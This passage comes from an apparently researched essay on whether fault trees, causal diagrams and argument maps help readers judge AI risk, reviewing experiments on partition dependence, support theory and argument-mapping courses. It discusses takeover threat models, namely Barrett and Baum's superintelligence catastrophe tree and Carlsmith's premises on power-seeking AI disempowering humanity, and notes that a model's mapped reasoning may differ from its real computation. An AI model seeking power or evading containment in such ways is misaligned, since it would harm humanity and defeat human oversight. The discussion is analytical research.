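Neither difference is statistically significant. With groups this small, though, the results for the bank balance are compatible with the diagram helping or harming by about 20 percentage points. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the diagram from that of the lesson.

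The errors in the epidemic problem are relevant to maps with reinforcing loops. Half of the participants chose a graph in which growth kept accelerating, although the disease would run out of healthy people to infect. If readers of AI risk maps reason the same way, they may expect runaway growth even where a balancing loop would eventually stop it.

None of these experiments used an AI risk argument. The arithmetic is the same for AI systems as for shoppers or bathwater, so there is good reason to expect similar mistakes. But someone drafting AI policy has more than ten minutes and can use a spreadsheet. If a regulator publishes a monthly count of flawed systems, nobody has to infer the total from releases. Misjudgment is a greater danger for stocks that nobody counts, such as undiscovered flaws.

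A mapmaker could write the break-even point beside the arrow: "the total falls only if developers add fewer than 40 a month". This is the one number readers need to tell whether the problem is growing, but no one has tested whether they would use it.

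## Missing branches and long chains of steps

Numbers beside the arrows can't help readers with a cause that is missing from the map. A commenter noticed that Cottier and Shah's map of AI risk had no box for whether developers will be careful of their own accord. Experiments with fault trees suggest that many readers would have missed this omission.

### Why the car won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch.

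Two other groups saw trees without three of the named branches. The deleted causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have grown to include them.

| Branch | Full tree | Tree without starting system, ignition and mischief | Tree without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
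| Ignition | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Consistent answer for "all other problems" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The students moved only about 16% of the missing share to "all other problems" in one case and 28% in the other, and the rest to the branches they could still see. When the team repeated the study, people with a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

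Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6%. Those who saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches gave it 21.5%, but should have given it 44.1% to be consistent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics' answer rose by 41% of the amount it should have, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference could be due to chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

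The consistent answers in the table come from the students who saw the full tree, not from repair records. So the experiment shows that the groups contradicted each other, but not which was closer to the truth. Perhaps the students who saw the full tree gave mischief 5% only because it had its own branch.

### Three explanations, and a fourth

Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the error. People may forget causes that they can't see. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a faulty spark plug under "engine" if there is no branch for ignition. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested all three explanations and found that forgetting was a broad problem and that ambiguity made it worse when the tree's designers couldn't remove it, but that trust in the tree explained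 none of the error.

This suggests that a disclaimer is unlikely to protect a map's readers. A warning that the tree was incomplete could have corrected readers if they had trusted it too much, but it doesn't remind them of a specific missing branch, such as the ignition. The original instructions warned students that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and the students still underestimated what was missing.

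Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that none of these explanations is sufficient. They think people start by giving every listed possibility equal probability and then adjust too little. Judgements therefore depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They observed it in five studies, and it was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

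Equal shares would be 14% each on the full tree and 25% each on a tree with four branches, which helps explain why battery and fuel grew when other branches disappeared. It can't be the whole explanation, because the students who saw the tree without ignition gave "all other problems" 14%, further below the consistent answer than an equal share would have been. Forgetting probably explains much of the rest.

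### Splitting a cause makes it look bigger

If deleting branches makes their causes seem less likely, drawing more branches should do the opposite, as Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) predicts. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description that lists specific possibilities usually gets a higher probability, because it reminds people of a possibility or makes one more prominent.

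*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 59 junior doctors at Stanford, who all read the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but on the long list the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

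The wording can also affect what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a case of fever and headache and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

A mapmaker who draws one box for misuse and five for accidents could therefore make accidents seem more likely, even to a reader who disagrees with the mapmaker about both. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Partition dependence is stronger when people know less, and nobody has experience of AI catastrophes, whereas doctors deal with abdominal pain all the time. But many readers of AI risk maps already have firm opinions, which might weaken the effect.

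### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one of the most detailed fault trees of AI risk. Its top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI that has repeatedly improved itself, become far more intelligent than people and gained the power to take over the world. Six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
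- people build a "seed AI" that can start the process;
- attempts to contain the AI fail;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain. They included catch-all boxes, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", but only in the lower parts of the tree. No box beside the top event covers other AI catastrophes, such as people using AI to attack each other, or the gradual weakening of society that Kasirzadeh describes. They say they chose this scope deliberately. But, like the students who forgot the ignition, a reader who uses the tree to estimate the total danger from AI will probably forget what lies outside it.

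A catch-all box can also hide the most important case. Under artificial general intelligence (AGI), the tree has one box for networks or organisations of AIs and another for "other AGI". An AGI developed from a single large language model would probably belong in "other AGI", and few readers in 2016 would have given that box most of the probability.

Some changes to the tree wouldn't alter its logic but would probably alter a reader's estimates. The tree's three main routes to a seed AI are a novel design, whole brain emulation, and "other". A reader who starts by giving each route an equal chance of coming first will give brain emulation 33%. The tree divides novel designs into four kinds one level down. If Barrett and Baum had put those four on the main level, there would be six routes, and the same reader would start with 17% for brain emulation.

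The tree also divides some of the six conditions in more detail than others. It has 30 boxes for human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, covering three approaches, five ways each could fail and two times at which each failure could happen. It has none below the conditions about deterrence and about the AI making its own goals safe. Support theory predicts that readers will consider human failure more likely than they would if it had a single box. Putting numbers in the boxes may raise their estimates further. Each approach has ten possible failures, any one of which is enough, so a reader who cautiously gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent gets a 65% chance that the approach fails.

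Other changes would alter the logic, and with it the correct answer. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and openness to further training. They join them with a gate labelled "AND/OR?", because nobody knows whether one working measure would be enough or all four are necessary. If each has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that the AI is unsafe is

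- 0.2⁴ = 0.16% if one working measure is enough;
- 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% if all four are necessary.

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability. If the versions are equally likely, the result is about 30%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that all four are necessary. Finding out which gate is right would help much more than better estimates of the individual failure rates.

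The tree also assumes that a superintelligence with the power to take over is not a catastrophe in itself. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that people could dispute this. A reader who thinks losing control of the future is already catastrophic would delete the last three conditions. If every condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, deleting those three raises the probability of catastrophe from 1.6% to 12.5%.

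### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of steps in the AI risk debate comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which is about whether AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, military strategy and persuasion among these tasks.

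Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
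| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total is therefore about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Modest changes to several premises can produce a shift that large. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

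He also rewrote the argument in several ways to check whether the wording was affecting his answer. A version with only three premises also gave about 5%. He doubts this does much to rule out bias, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The figure covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves out scenarios that don't centre on misaligned AI seeking power, such as AI giving the wrong people power. Nuclear engineers might draw his argument as a single path through an event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes these diagrams, which start with one event and branch wherever a safeguard could succeed or fail. A complete tree would also show what could follow a failed attempt to seize power, such as strict regulation or a second attempt.

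### Whether multiplying steps gives too low an answer

The probability of a chain falls quickly as it gets longer, even if each step is likely:

| Probability of each step | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% |

This arithmetic is correct, but the result is only as accurate as the probabilities used. In 2016 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to get a total that is far too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had done four of them, the same reasoning put his chances at 25%, while prediction markets put them at 74%.

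Yudkowsky mainly complains that people multiply the wrong probabilities. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, if Trump has already won several contests, he is more popular than Silver thought. Carlsmith does make each premise conditional on the earlier ones, but Yudkowsky doubts that knowing the rule is enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when it happens.

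Carlsmith's third and fifth premises show how much this could matter. Both are more likely if, for example, new AI abilities tend to appear suddenly, which would give people little time to make systems safe or to stop one that misbehaves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is like this, in which case each premise has a 70% chance of being true. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, both premises have a probability of 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 16%. But the probability that both are true is

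0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 25%

Someone who assumed the third premise was true, and adjusted fully for it, would have given the fifth premise 62.5% instead of 40%. With that figure, Carlsmith's total would be 8%. It is hard for anyone, possibly including Carlsmith, to check whether he adjusted enough.

A chain can also understate the probability of its conclusion if a listed step isn't necessary, like the steps that Aird's extra arrows skip. For example, Carlsmith's calculation leaves out catastrophes in which safe systems are only slightly harder to build than dangerous ones, but a careless developer releases a dangerous one.

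Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Partition dependence would have a similar effect, because people would start from equal shares of 50% for true and false and adjust too little. If someone's real belief in each of six premises is 90%, but they move a fifth of the way towards 50% and write 82%, multiplying the six gives 30% instead of 53%.

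This objection is weaker against Carlsmith than it looks. A pull towards 50% lowers his probabilities for the premises he finds likely but raises them for the two he finds unlikely. If all six probabilities have moved a tenth of the way towards 50%, correcting them raises his total only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The links between his premises are probably a bigger concern than this pull towards 50%.

Yudkowsky's "egregious example" of the fallacy was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. (Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one was by far the most likely, and he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter who partly defended Yudkowsky pointed out how hard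 it is to condition properly in a list of about 30 steps. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, cryonics had perhaps become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival.

Kaufman is right that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is sound, so a critic has to say which number is wrong. Little evidence shows that the errors usually push the total down. Trump's victory is only one case, and Yudkowsky chose it after Silver's estimate had started to look bad. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the method gives systematically low answers, but its author is only 75% confident that its claims are largely correct. But a former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that the project's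 best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

### When a chain seems too likely

Most people read a chain of boxes as a story instead of multiplying the probabilities of its steps. A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail is another thing that has to happen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although relations could have broken down for many other reasons.

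This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about it may find long multiplications more persuasive than they should. Carlsmith's six premises can lead to either error. Someone who reads the whole argument and then writes down a single probability may overestimate it, while multiplying six cautious numbers may produce an estimate that is too low. Chin's flowcharts, which have no numbers, seem more likely to lead to overestimates.

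Showing only one outcome could also lead readers to overrate it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his stay in hospital or die during it, the two averages came to 99%. People apparently overrate an outcome when it has several alternatives that aren't named, as happens when a reader sees only the route to an AI takeover.

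Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up the alternatives and comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. Alongside Carlsmith's six steps, a mapmaker could draw equally detailed routes in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI safe, or an early failed takeover leads governments to shut down the most dangerous systems. The reader could then estimate the chance of catastrophe both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product is 5%, at least one is wrong, and the reader can check whether they underestimated any premise or whether one isn't necessary.

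## What argument-mapping experiments have measured

Argument maps should make it easier to spot an unnecessary or missing premise in an argument like Carlsmith's. Researchers have tested them much more thoroughly than maps of AI risk, mostly on university students. Their experiments cover three separate questions:

- whether a course in drawing argument maps makes people better at reasoning in general;
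- whether reading a finished map helps people understand an argument;
- whether people learn more by making a map than by reading one.

The most impressive results come from courses in argument mapping. But most people who come across a map of AI risk have never taken such a course and didn't draw the map, so they need to know whether reading a map helps.

### Courses in argument mapping

In a typical exercise, a student reads a short text, picks out its conclusion and premises, and draws how they fit together. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses built on such exercises. Each study tested students' critical thinking at the start and end of the course. Scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses. The standard deviation measures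 how widely scores are spread, and a gain or difference in these units is called an effect size, or d. A gain of 0.7 would move an average student above about three-quarters of the class's starting scores.

Students would have made some of that gain anyway. Van Gelder cites estimates that they gain about 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from critical-thinking courses of all kinds. At face value, the gain from a mapping course is about 0.36 larger than the gain from another critical-thinking course, a difference roughly half the headline figure. This comparison is uncertain because the figures come from different students taking different tests.

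Mapping may not have caused the larger gains in the intensive courses, since those courses also had more homework and more skilled instructors. Separating these causes would require a trial that randomly assigned a large number of students to either a mapping course or a similar course without maps. In 2015, van Gelder wrote that nobody had run such a trial. He blamed practical difficulties, such as university bureaucracy and the problem of making two courses alike in everything except the maps.

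### The Princeton seminar

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) added a control group in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped passages from published philosophy. The control group was 56 other first-year students. Many of them had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't get a place, so the two groups probably had similar interests, although the researchers did not assign students at random.

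Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The questions were very different from the seminar's exercises. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and control students got 0.5 more.

Cullen and colleagues give the difference between these gains as d = 0.71. They appear to have divided by the spread of the students' gains, which was about 2.9 questions. Dividing instead by the spread of scores before the course, which was 4.1 questions, gives about 0.5. When they adjusted for the students' starting scores, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or a little under 0.4 on the same scale. That is still a worthwhile improvement, but 0.71 makes it look larger than it would on the scale van Gelder used.

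The measured effect also depends on the test. Most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share some questions, so students may score higher the second time partly because they remember them. Cullen and colleagues cite other mapping courses whose students took both this test and the law-school questions, and the effect was a third as large on the law-school questions. If the same ratio held for van Gelder's intensive courses, their effect of 0.85 would fall to about 0.28.

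Students who choose a seminar may differ from those who don't. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, reanalysed the Princeton data and found that the seminar students had lower scores on the SAT, the university admission test. When they adjusted for this and other known differences in several ways, the seminar's estimated benefit stayed between 1.4 and 1.7 questions. But they calculated that a hidden trait could explain the result if it made some students 1.6 times as likely as otherwise similar students to take the seminar. Their example is feeling in need of help with logic, since students who felt that way might also have had more to gain.

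The essays are weaker evidence. Cullen and colleagues compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from a large lecture course, who had the same readings and topics. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay judged the seminar students' essays to be better structured and more accurate, with an overall difference of d = 0.87. With so few seminar essays, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48. Students in a seminar of 15 would also probably write better essays than students in a large lecture course even without argument mapping.

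### Maps or good teaching?

Even if the seminar caused the whole gain, the maps may not be the reason. Cullen and colleagues say their study can't show whether the maps were responsible, because the control students had no intensive training in analysing arguments without maps. The seminar students practised for at least ten hours a week, or about 120 hours in all. Three instructors helped each class of fifteen, and every student received written comments on each week's work. With that much practice and feedback, students might have gained nearly as much using numbered lists of premises.

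Van der Brugge, one of the study's co-authors, leans towards this explanation. In *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018), she concludes that mapping probably succeeds because of its role in teaching. A teacher can see from a map which premise a student has misplaced, a mistake that a vague essay can hide. If she is right, people who study a map of AI risk on their own will miss much of the benefit, because they have nobody to correct them. Mapping doesn't guarantee good results even in a classroom. Van der Brugge also reviewed a Melbourne project that combined mapping with other proven teaching methods in the hope of dramatic improvements, and its results were mixed.

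*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* describes a trial with 81 psychology undergraduates. One group learned argument mapping, another learned to show an argument's structure in hierarchical outlines, and a third served as a control. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, a thesis that seems to cover the same trial, reports that after six weeks both trained groups did better than the control group on inductive reasoning (drawing general conclusions from particular cases). So people can get at least some of the benefit without maps. But with only about 27 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between maps and outlines.

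In 2018, Cullen and colleagues announced laboratory experiments that would have tested the maps more directly. One group of beginners would learn from diagrams and the other from prose, then both would answer questions about the structure of short arguments while looking at either a map or a matching verbal description. The team doesn't seem to have published the results. The closest study is a pilot by Cullen and Sharma, *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, which gave people the same political argument as a map or as prose. Participants took a comprehension quiz, but the report gives results only for their attitudes to the argument and to the people who accept it.

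The wider evidence also includes few large experiments. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education. It classes 34 of them as quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups without assigning people at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. These counts are approximate because the review has no category for randomised experiments, although it includes some, and it gives the size of one study as 190 students in one place and 201 in another. But its main recommendation is to run large randomised trials, and van Gelder made much the same point in his complaint ten years earlier.

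Smaller changes to a course may help too. *Diagrams That Really Are Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2006) found a significant benefit from argument diagrams in an introductory philosophy course, even after allowing for several other explanations.

### Reading a finished map

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, tested students who had attended only one introductory lecture, which makes them more like the readers of an AI risk map. In the first experiment, 131 students spent ten minutes studying an argument about whether computers can think, either as ordinary text or as a map with the same 30 statements. In the second, 286 students had 15 minutes to study an argument of either 30 or 50 statements about the causes of aggression. A week later, 199 of them took the test again.

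| Test | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|
| **Computers: 30 statements** | | |
| Recall (out of 28) | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| **Aggression: 30 statements** | | |
| Recall (out of 24) | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Recall after a week (out of 24) | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| **Aggression: 50 statements** | | |
| Recall (out of 24) | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Recall after a week (out of 24) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

In both experiments, students who read a map remembered more immediately afterwards. After a week, their advantage was no longer statistically significant. The advantage also looked smaller for the longer argument, although that could be due to chance. Many maps of AI risk have more than 50 boxes, and the format may not help readers remember them much.

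The comprehension test asked whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the claim that computers can think. Guessing every answer would get about six right, so neither group did well. Their scores did not differ significantly.

This test is more relevant to causal maps than the memory tests are, because it requires readers to combine links. An argument map shows how a statement bears on the box directly above it, not on the final conclusion. For example, "Careless firms lose customers" is an objection to the conclusion that competition will make AI less safe. "Customers can't tell which firms are careless" is an objection to that objection, so it supports the conclusion. To see this, a reader has to combine two reversals, as with two minus signs along a route in a causal map. Maps did not help students with such questions, but the students had to answer from memory and might have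 done better with the map in front of them.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, gave 204 American adults either verbal logic puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, or visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. Participants answered each puzzle, read an AI system's reasoning and could then change their answer. Some saw the reasoning as an argument map, which they could keep while deciding, and others saw the same statements as text with headings and bullet points. In 5 of the 15 puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

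On the verbal puzzles, people with a map were 14 percentage points less likely to follow the AI to a wrong answer and 13 points more likely to correct its mistake. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On the visual puzzles, maps made people 23 points worse at catching mistakes and more likely to reject correct answers. Wang and colleagues explain that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. Each link in a verbal puzzle is an inference that the reader can check, but in a visual puzzle the reader has to turn shapes into statements and then compare those statements with the picture.

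This is the best evidence here that a finished argument map can help an untrained reader. The result is encouraging because AI risk arguments are mostly verbal and many are hard. But the puzzles contained all the facts participants needed, so a careful reader could find any essential fact that the AI's reasoning left out. Nobody can give the reader of an AI risk map a complete list of relevant facts, so the same reader might find a bad inference but overlook a missing cause.

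Participants' opinions of the maps were a poor guide to how much the maps helped. People solving verbal puzzles were less satisfied with the maps than with text. People solving visual puzzles were more satisfied with the maps, even though the maps made them worse at catching mistakes. User ratings should therefore carry little weight. For example, *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) reports that students often edited their arguments visually and found this helpful, but this doesn't show that their arguments improved.

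*Glassbox* (2026) describes a system that maps a language model's reasoning. In most tests, the maps left the accuracy of the model's answers roughly unchanged, though two kinds of map lowered it by about five points in one test. The project has not yet tested whether the maps help people find errors planted in them. *Glassbox* also warns that a map shows the reasoning a model states, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer.

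### Making a map

In their third experiment, Dwyer and colleagues asked 136 students to work with a 30-statement text about the right to bear arms. One group filled in 12 blank boxes in an argument map, another filled in 12 blank lines in an outline, and a third summarised the text on a blank page. The map group averaged 9.4 out of 24 on a memory test, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8.

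The map and the outline did significantly better than the summary, but did not differ significantly from each other after the researchers allowed for reasoning ability. The researchers suggest that arranging statements in a hierarchy may matter more than the layout of a map. That may be right, but the 1.6-point gap between the map and the outline is large enough that a bigger experiment might well confirm it.

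The students only copied statements into a structure someone else had designed. They didn't have to decide which premises belonged together, which is the hard part of making a map. The experiment also had no group that only read the finished map, so it can't show whether making a map is better than reading one.

Studies of concept maps provide more evidence on that question. In a concept map, boxes contain ideas, and links with labels such as "causes" or "is part of" show how the ideas are related. A 2018 meta-analysis by Schroeder and colleagues pooled 142 comparisons between concept maps and other ways of learning. The average effect was 0.58 on a scale almost identical to d. It was 0.72 for people who made maps and 0.43 for people who studied them.

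Those two numbers don't come from a direct contest between making and studying. Each measures concept maps against whatever the other students in those experiments were doing, and Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023) shows how much that matters:

| What the other students did | Advantage of concept maps |
|---|---|
| Attended a lecture or discussion | 1.05 |
| Made or studied an outline | 0.48 |
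| Made or studied a list | 0.43 |
| Wrote a text | 0.39 |
| Studied a text | 0.29 |

The gap between 0.72 for making maps and 0.43 for studying them may be misleading. If the studies of making maps more often used lectures as the comparison, making maps would look better than studying them even if both were equally good. Making a map is still probably useful, because it had an advantage in some comparisons with other active work.

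The most relevant result for someone choosing between an AI risk map and an essay is probably that people with concept maps scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than people who had studied a text. At that difference, the average person with a map would score higher than about 61% of the text group, compared with 50% if maps made no difference. Most of the comparisons involved science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and learning an established subject is different from judging a disputed argument. Concept maps resemble causal maps in one respect, since their links can mean "causes", but a student can remember such a link without being able to predict its effects.

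People also make mistakes when they draw maps. Van Gelder says that mapping the argument in a short text can be surprisingly difficult even for philosophers. Students at Princeton often treated premises that depend on each other as independent reasons and left out important assumptions. Their instructors corrected these mistakes every week so the students could learn from them, but someone who reads an uncorrected map of AI risk may adopt its author's mistakes.

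### Arguments that don't fit the boxes

Argument maps show amounts and timing poorly, so they work best when the reader's main task is to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Van Gelder thinks training in mapping may improve some skills, such as verbal reasoning, more than others. The tests he discusses also cover decision making and judgements of likelihood, which depend on more than an argument's structure.

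If three weak reasons support a pause in AI development and one strong reason opposes it, a map shows three boxes against one. The software used at Princeton can mark a stronger reason with a thicker line, but readers can't tell from the lines whether the three weak reasons outweigh the strong one. The diagram's appearance may also sway them. In *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions*, Van Amelsvoort and Schilperoord showed people diagrams with empty boxes and asked them to imagine that the boxes contained arguments. The participants' choices depended on the number and size of the boxes.

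Mapmakers can also use layout to persuade. In *Show me your opinion*, people who had to make their own position clear in an argument diagram used space and graphics to separate or highlight arguments. Someone drawing an AI risk map might do the same unintentionally, for instance by placing the arguments they find convincing in the centre.

Arguments about accumulation cause a different problem, because a map can present them neatly and still be wrong. Consider this one:

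> Developers are adding fewer flawed AI systems each month. Therefore, the number of flawed systems in use is falling.

A student trained to look for unstated premises would notice that one is missing. The student could add "whenever additions fall, the total falls", which makes the argument logically valid, but the earlier table of flawed systems shows that this premise is false. The argument needs the premise "developers are adding fewer systems than they retire". Mapping can reveal the gap, but the student has to understand accumulation to fill it correctly. Given how badly graduate students did on the department-store test, many trained mappers might well choose the wrong premise.

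Feedback is even harder. An argument map could use "incidents lead to stricter rules" and "stricter rules reduce incidents" as joint premises for "incidents will settle down". A good mapper might improve the map by pointing out that this assumes regulators react promptly. But the map can't show how promptly they have to react to avoid the growing swings described earlier. Working that out requires calculating the effects around the loop year by year, and neither mapping an argument nor answering law-school questions gives people practice at that.

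None of the mapping experiments described here tested whether people could predict how a stock or a feedback loop would behave. Researchers could easily check whether mapping training carries over to such predictions by adding the department-store graph to the tests at the start and end of a mapping course, and giving the same tests to a similar class that learns to write outlines.

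## Whether maps improve decisions and settle disagreements

A policymaker who reads a map of AI risk probably has a decision to make, such as whether to limit computing power. Understanding the map helps them only if it improves that decision. Psychologists have tested whether causal diagrams improve decisions by giving people diagrams of everyday problems and asking what they would do.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

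In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 Americans to advise Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight. She could walk for half an hour every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct. One group saw only the question. The other two also saw an explanation of what affects body weight, either as text or as a causal diagram with plus and minus signs.

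Without an explanation, 89% of people chose the diet, compared with 83% of those given the text and 80% of those given the diagram. The diagram may have led some people to give bad advice. The share who told Jane to avoid her friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%, perhaps because the diagram showed an indirect route from her social life to her weight.

A question about managing type 2 diabetes had the opposite result. Among people who didn't have the disease, 70% chose the best advice without a diagram and 87% with one. The 23 people with diabetes seemed to do worse with the diagram, but the group was too small to be sure. Zheng and colleagues suspected that people find it hard to combine a diagram with what they already believe, and that diagrams therefore help most on unfamiliar subjects.

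Their last experiment supports this only in part. On a question about retirement savings, causal information cut the share of correct answers from 70% to 58%, whether or not people had made such choices before. On puzzles about made-up robots and aliens, people with diagrams were right 81% of the time, so most could read one. But on a new diabetes question, people without the disease did only slightly better with a diagram (75% against 69%), and the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that beginners benefit therefore comes from a single question, although the researchers found the benefit again when they repeated that question with new people.

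The results on confidence are more reassuring, because confidence and accuracy moved together and the diagrams didn't leave people surer of worse answers. The diagram reduced the share who felt very confident about Jane from 83% to 70%. Among people without diabetes, it raised that share from 42% to 69% on the first diabetes question.

AI risk is hard to classify as familiar or unfamiliar, because few people have any experience of AI policy but many have firm opinions about technology companies and regulation. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to explain their choices about health and money. A diagram again made people less accurate, with 50% answering correctly compared with 62% of those given no extra information. Many explanations drew on preferences unrelated to the diagram. One person, for example, chose exercise because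 "we're overmedicating people". Among people who saw a diagram, those who said they had no strong beliefs and relied on it alone were more likely to be right. If AI risk is similar, readers with strong views will benefit least from a map.

### How much of a map to show

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) suspected that the earlier diagrams had failed because they included more than each question needed. They first tested this with questions about body weight, then with 12 topics such as saving money, buying a house and getting people to vote. Each of the 12 topics had a full diagram with 12 boxes and a simple version with only the boxes and arrows that led to the correct answer.

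| Correct answers | No diagram | Simple diagram | Simple diagram plus two boxes | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 68% | 84% | | 68% |
| Twelve topics | 59% | 73% | | 60% |
| Twelve topics, new participants | 54% | 75% | 63% | 59% |

People with the full diagram did no better than people with none. In the last row, adding two boxes from the full diagram to the simple one removed more than half of the simple diagram's benefit, even though some of the added boxes should have helped people rule out a wrong answer.

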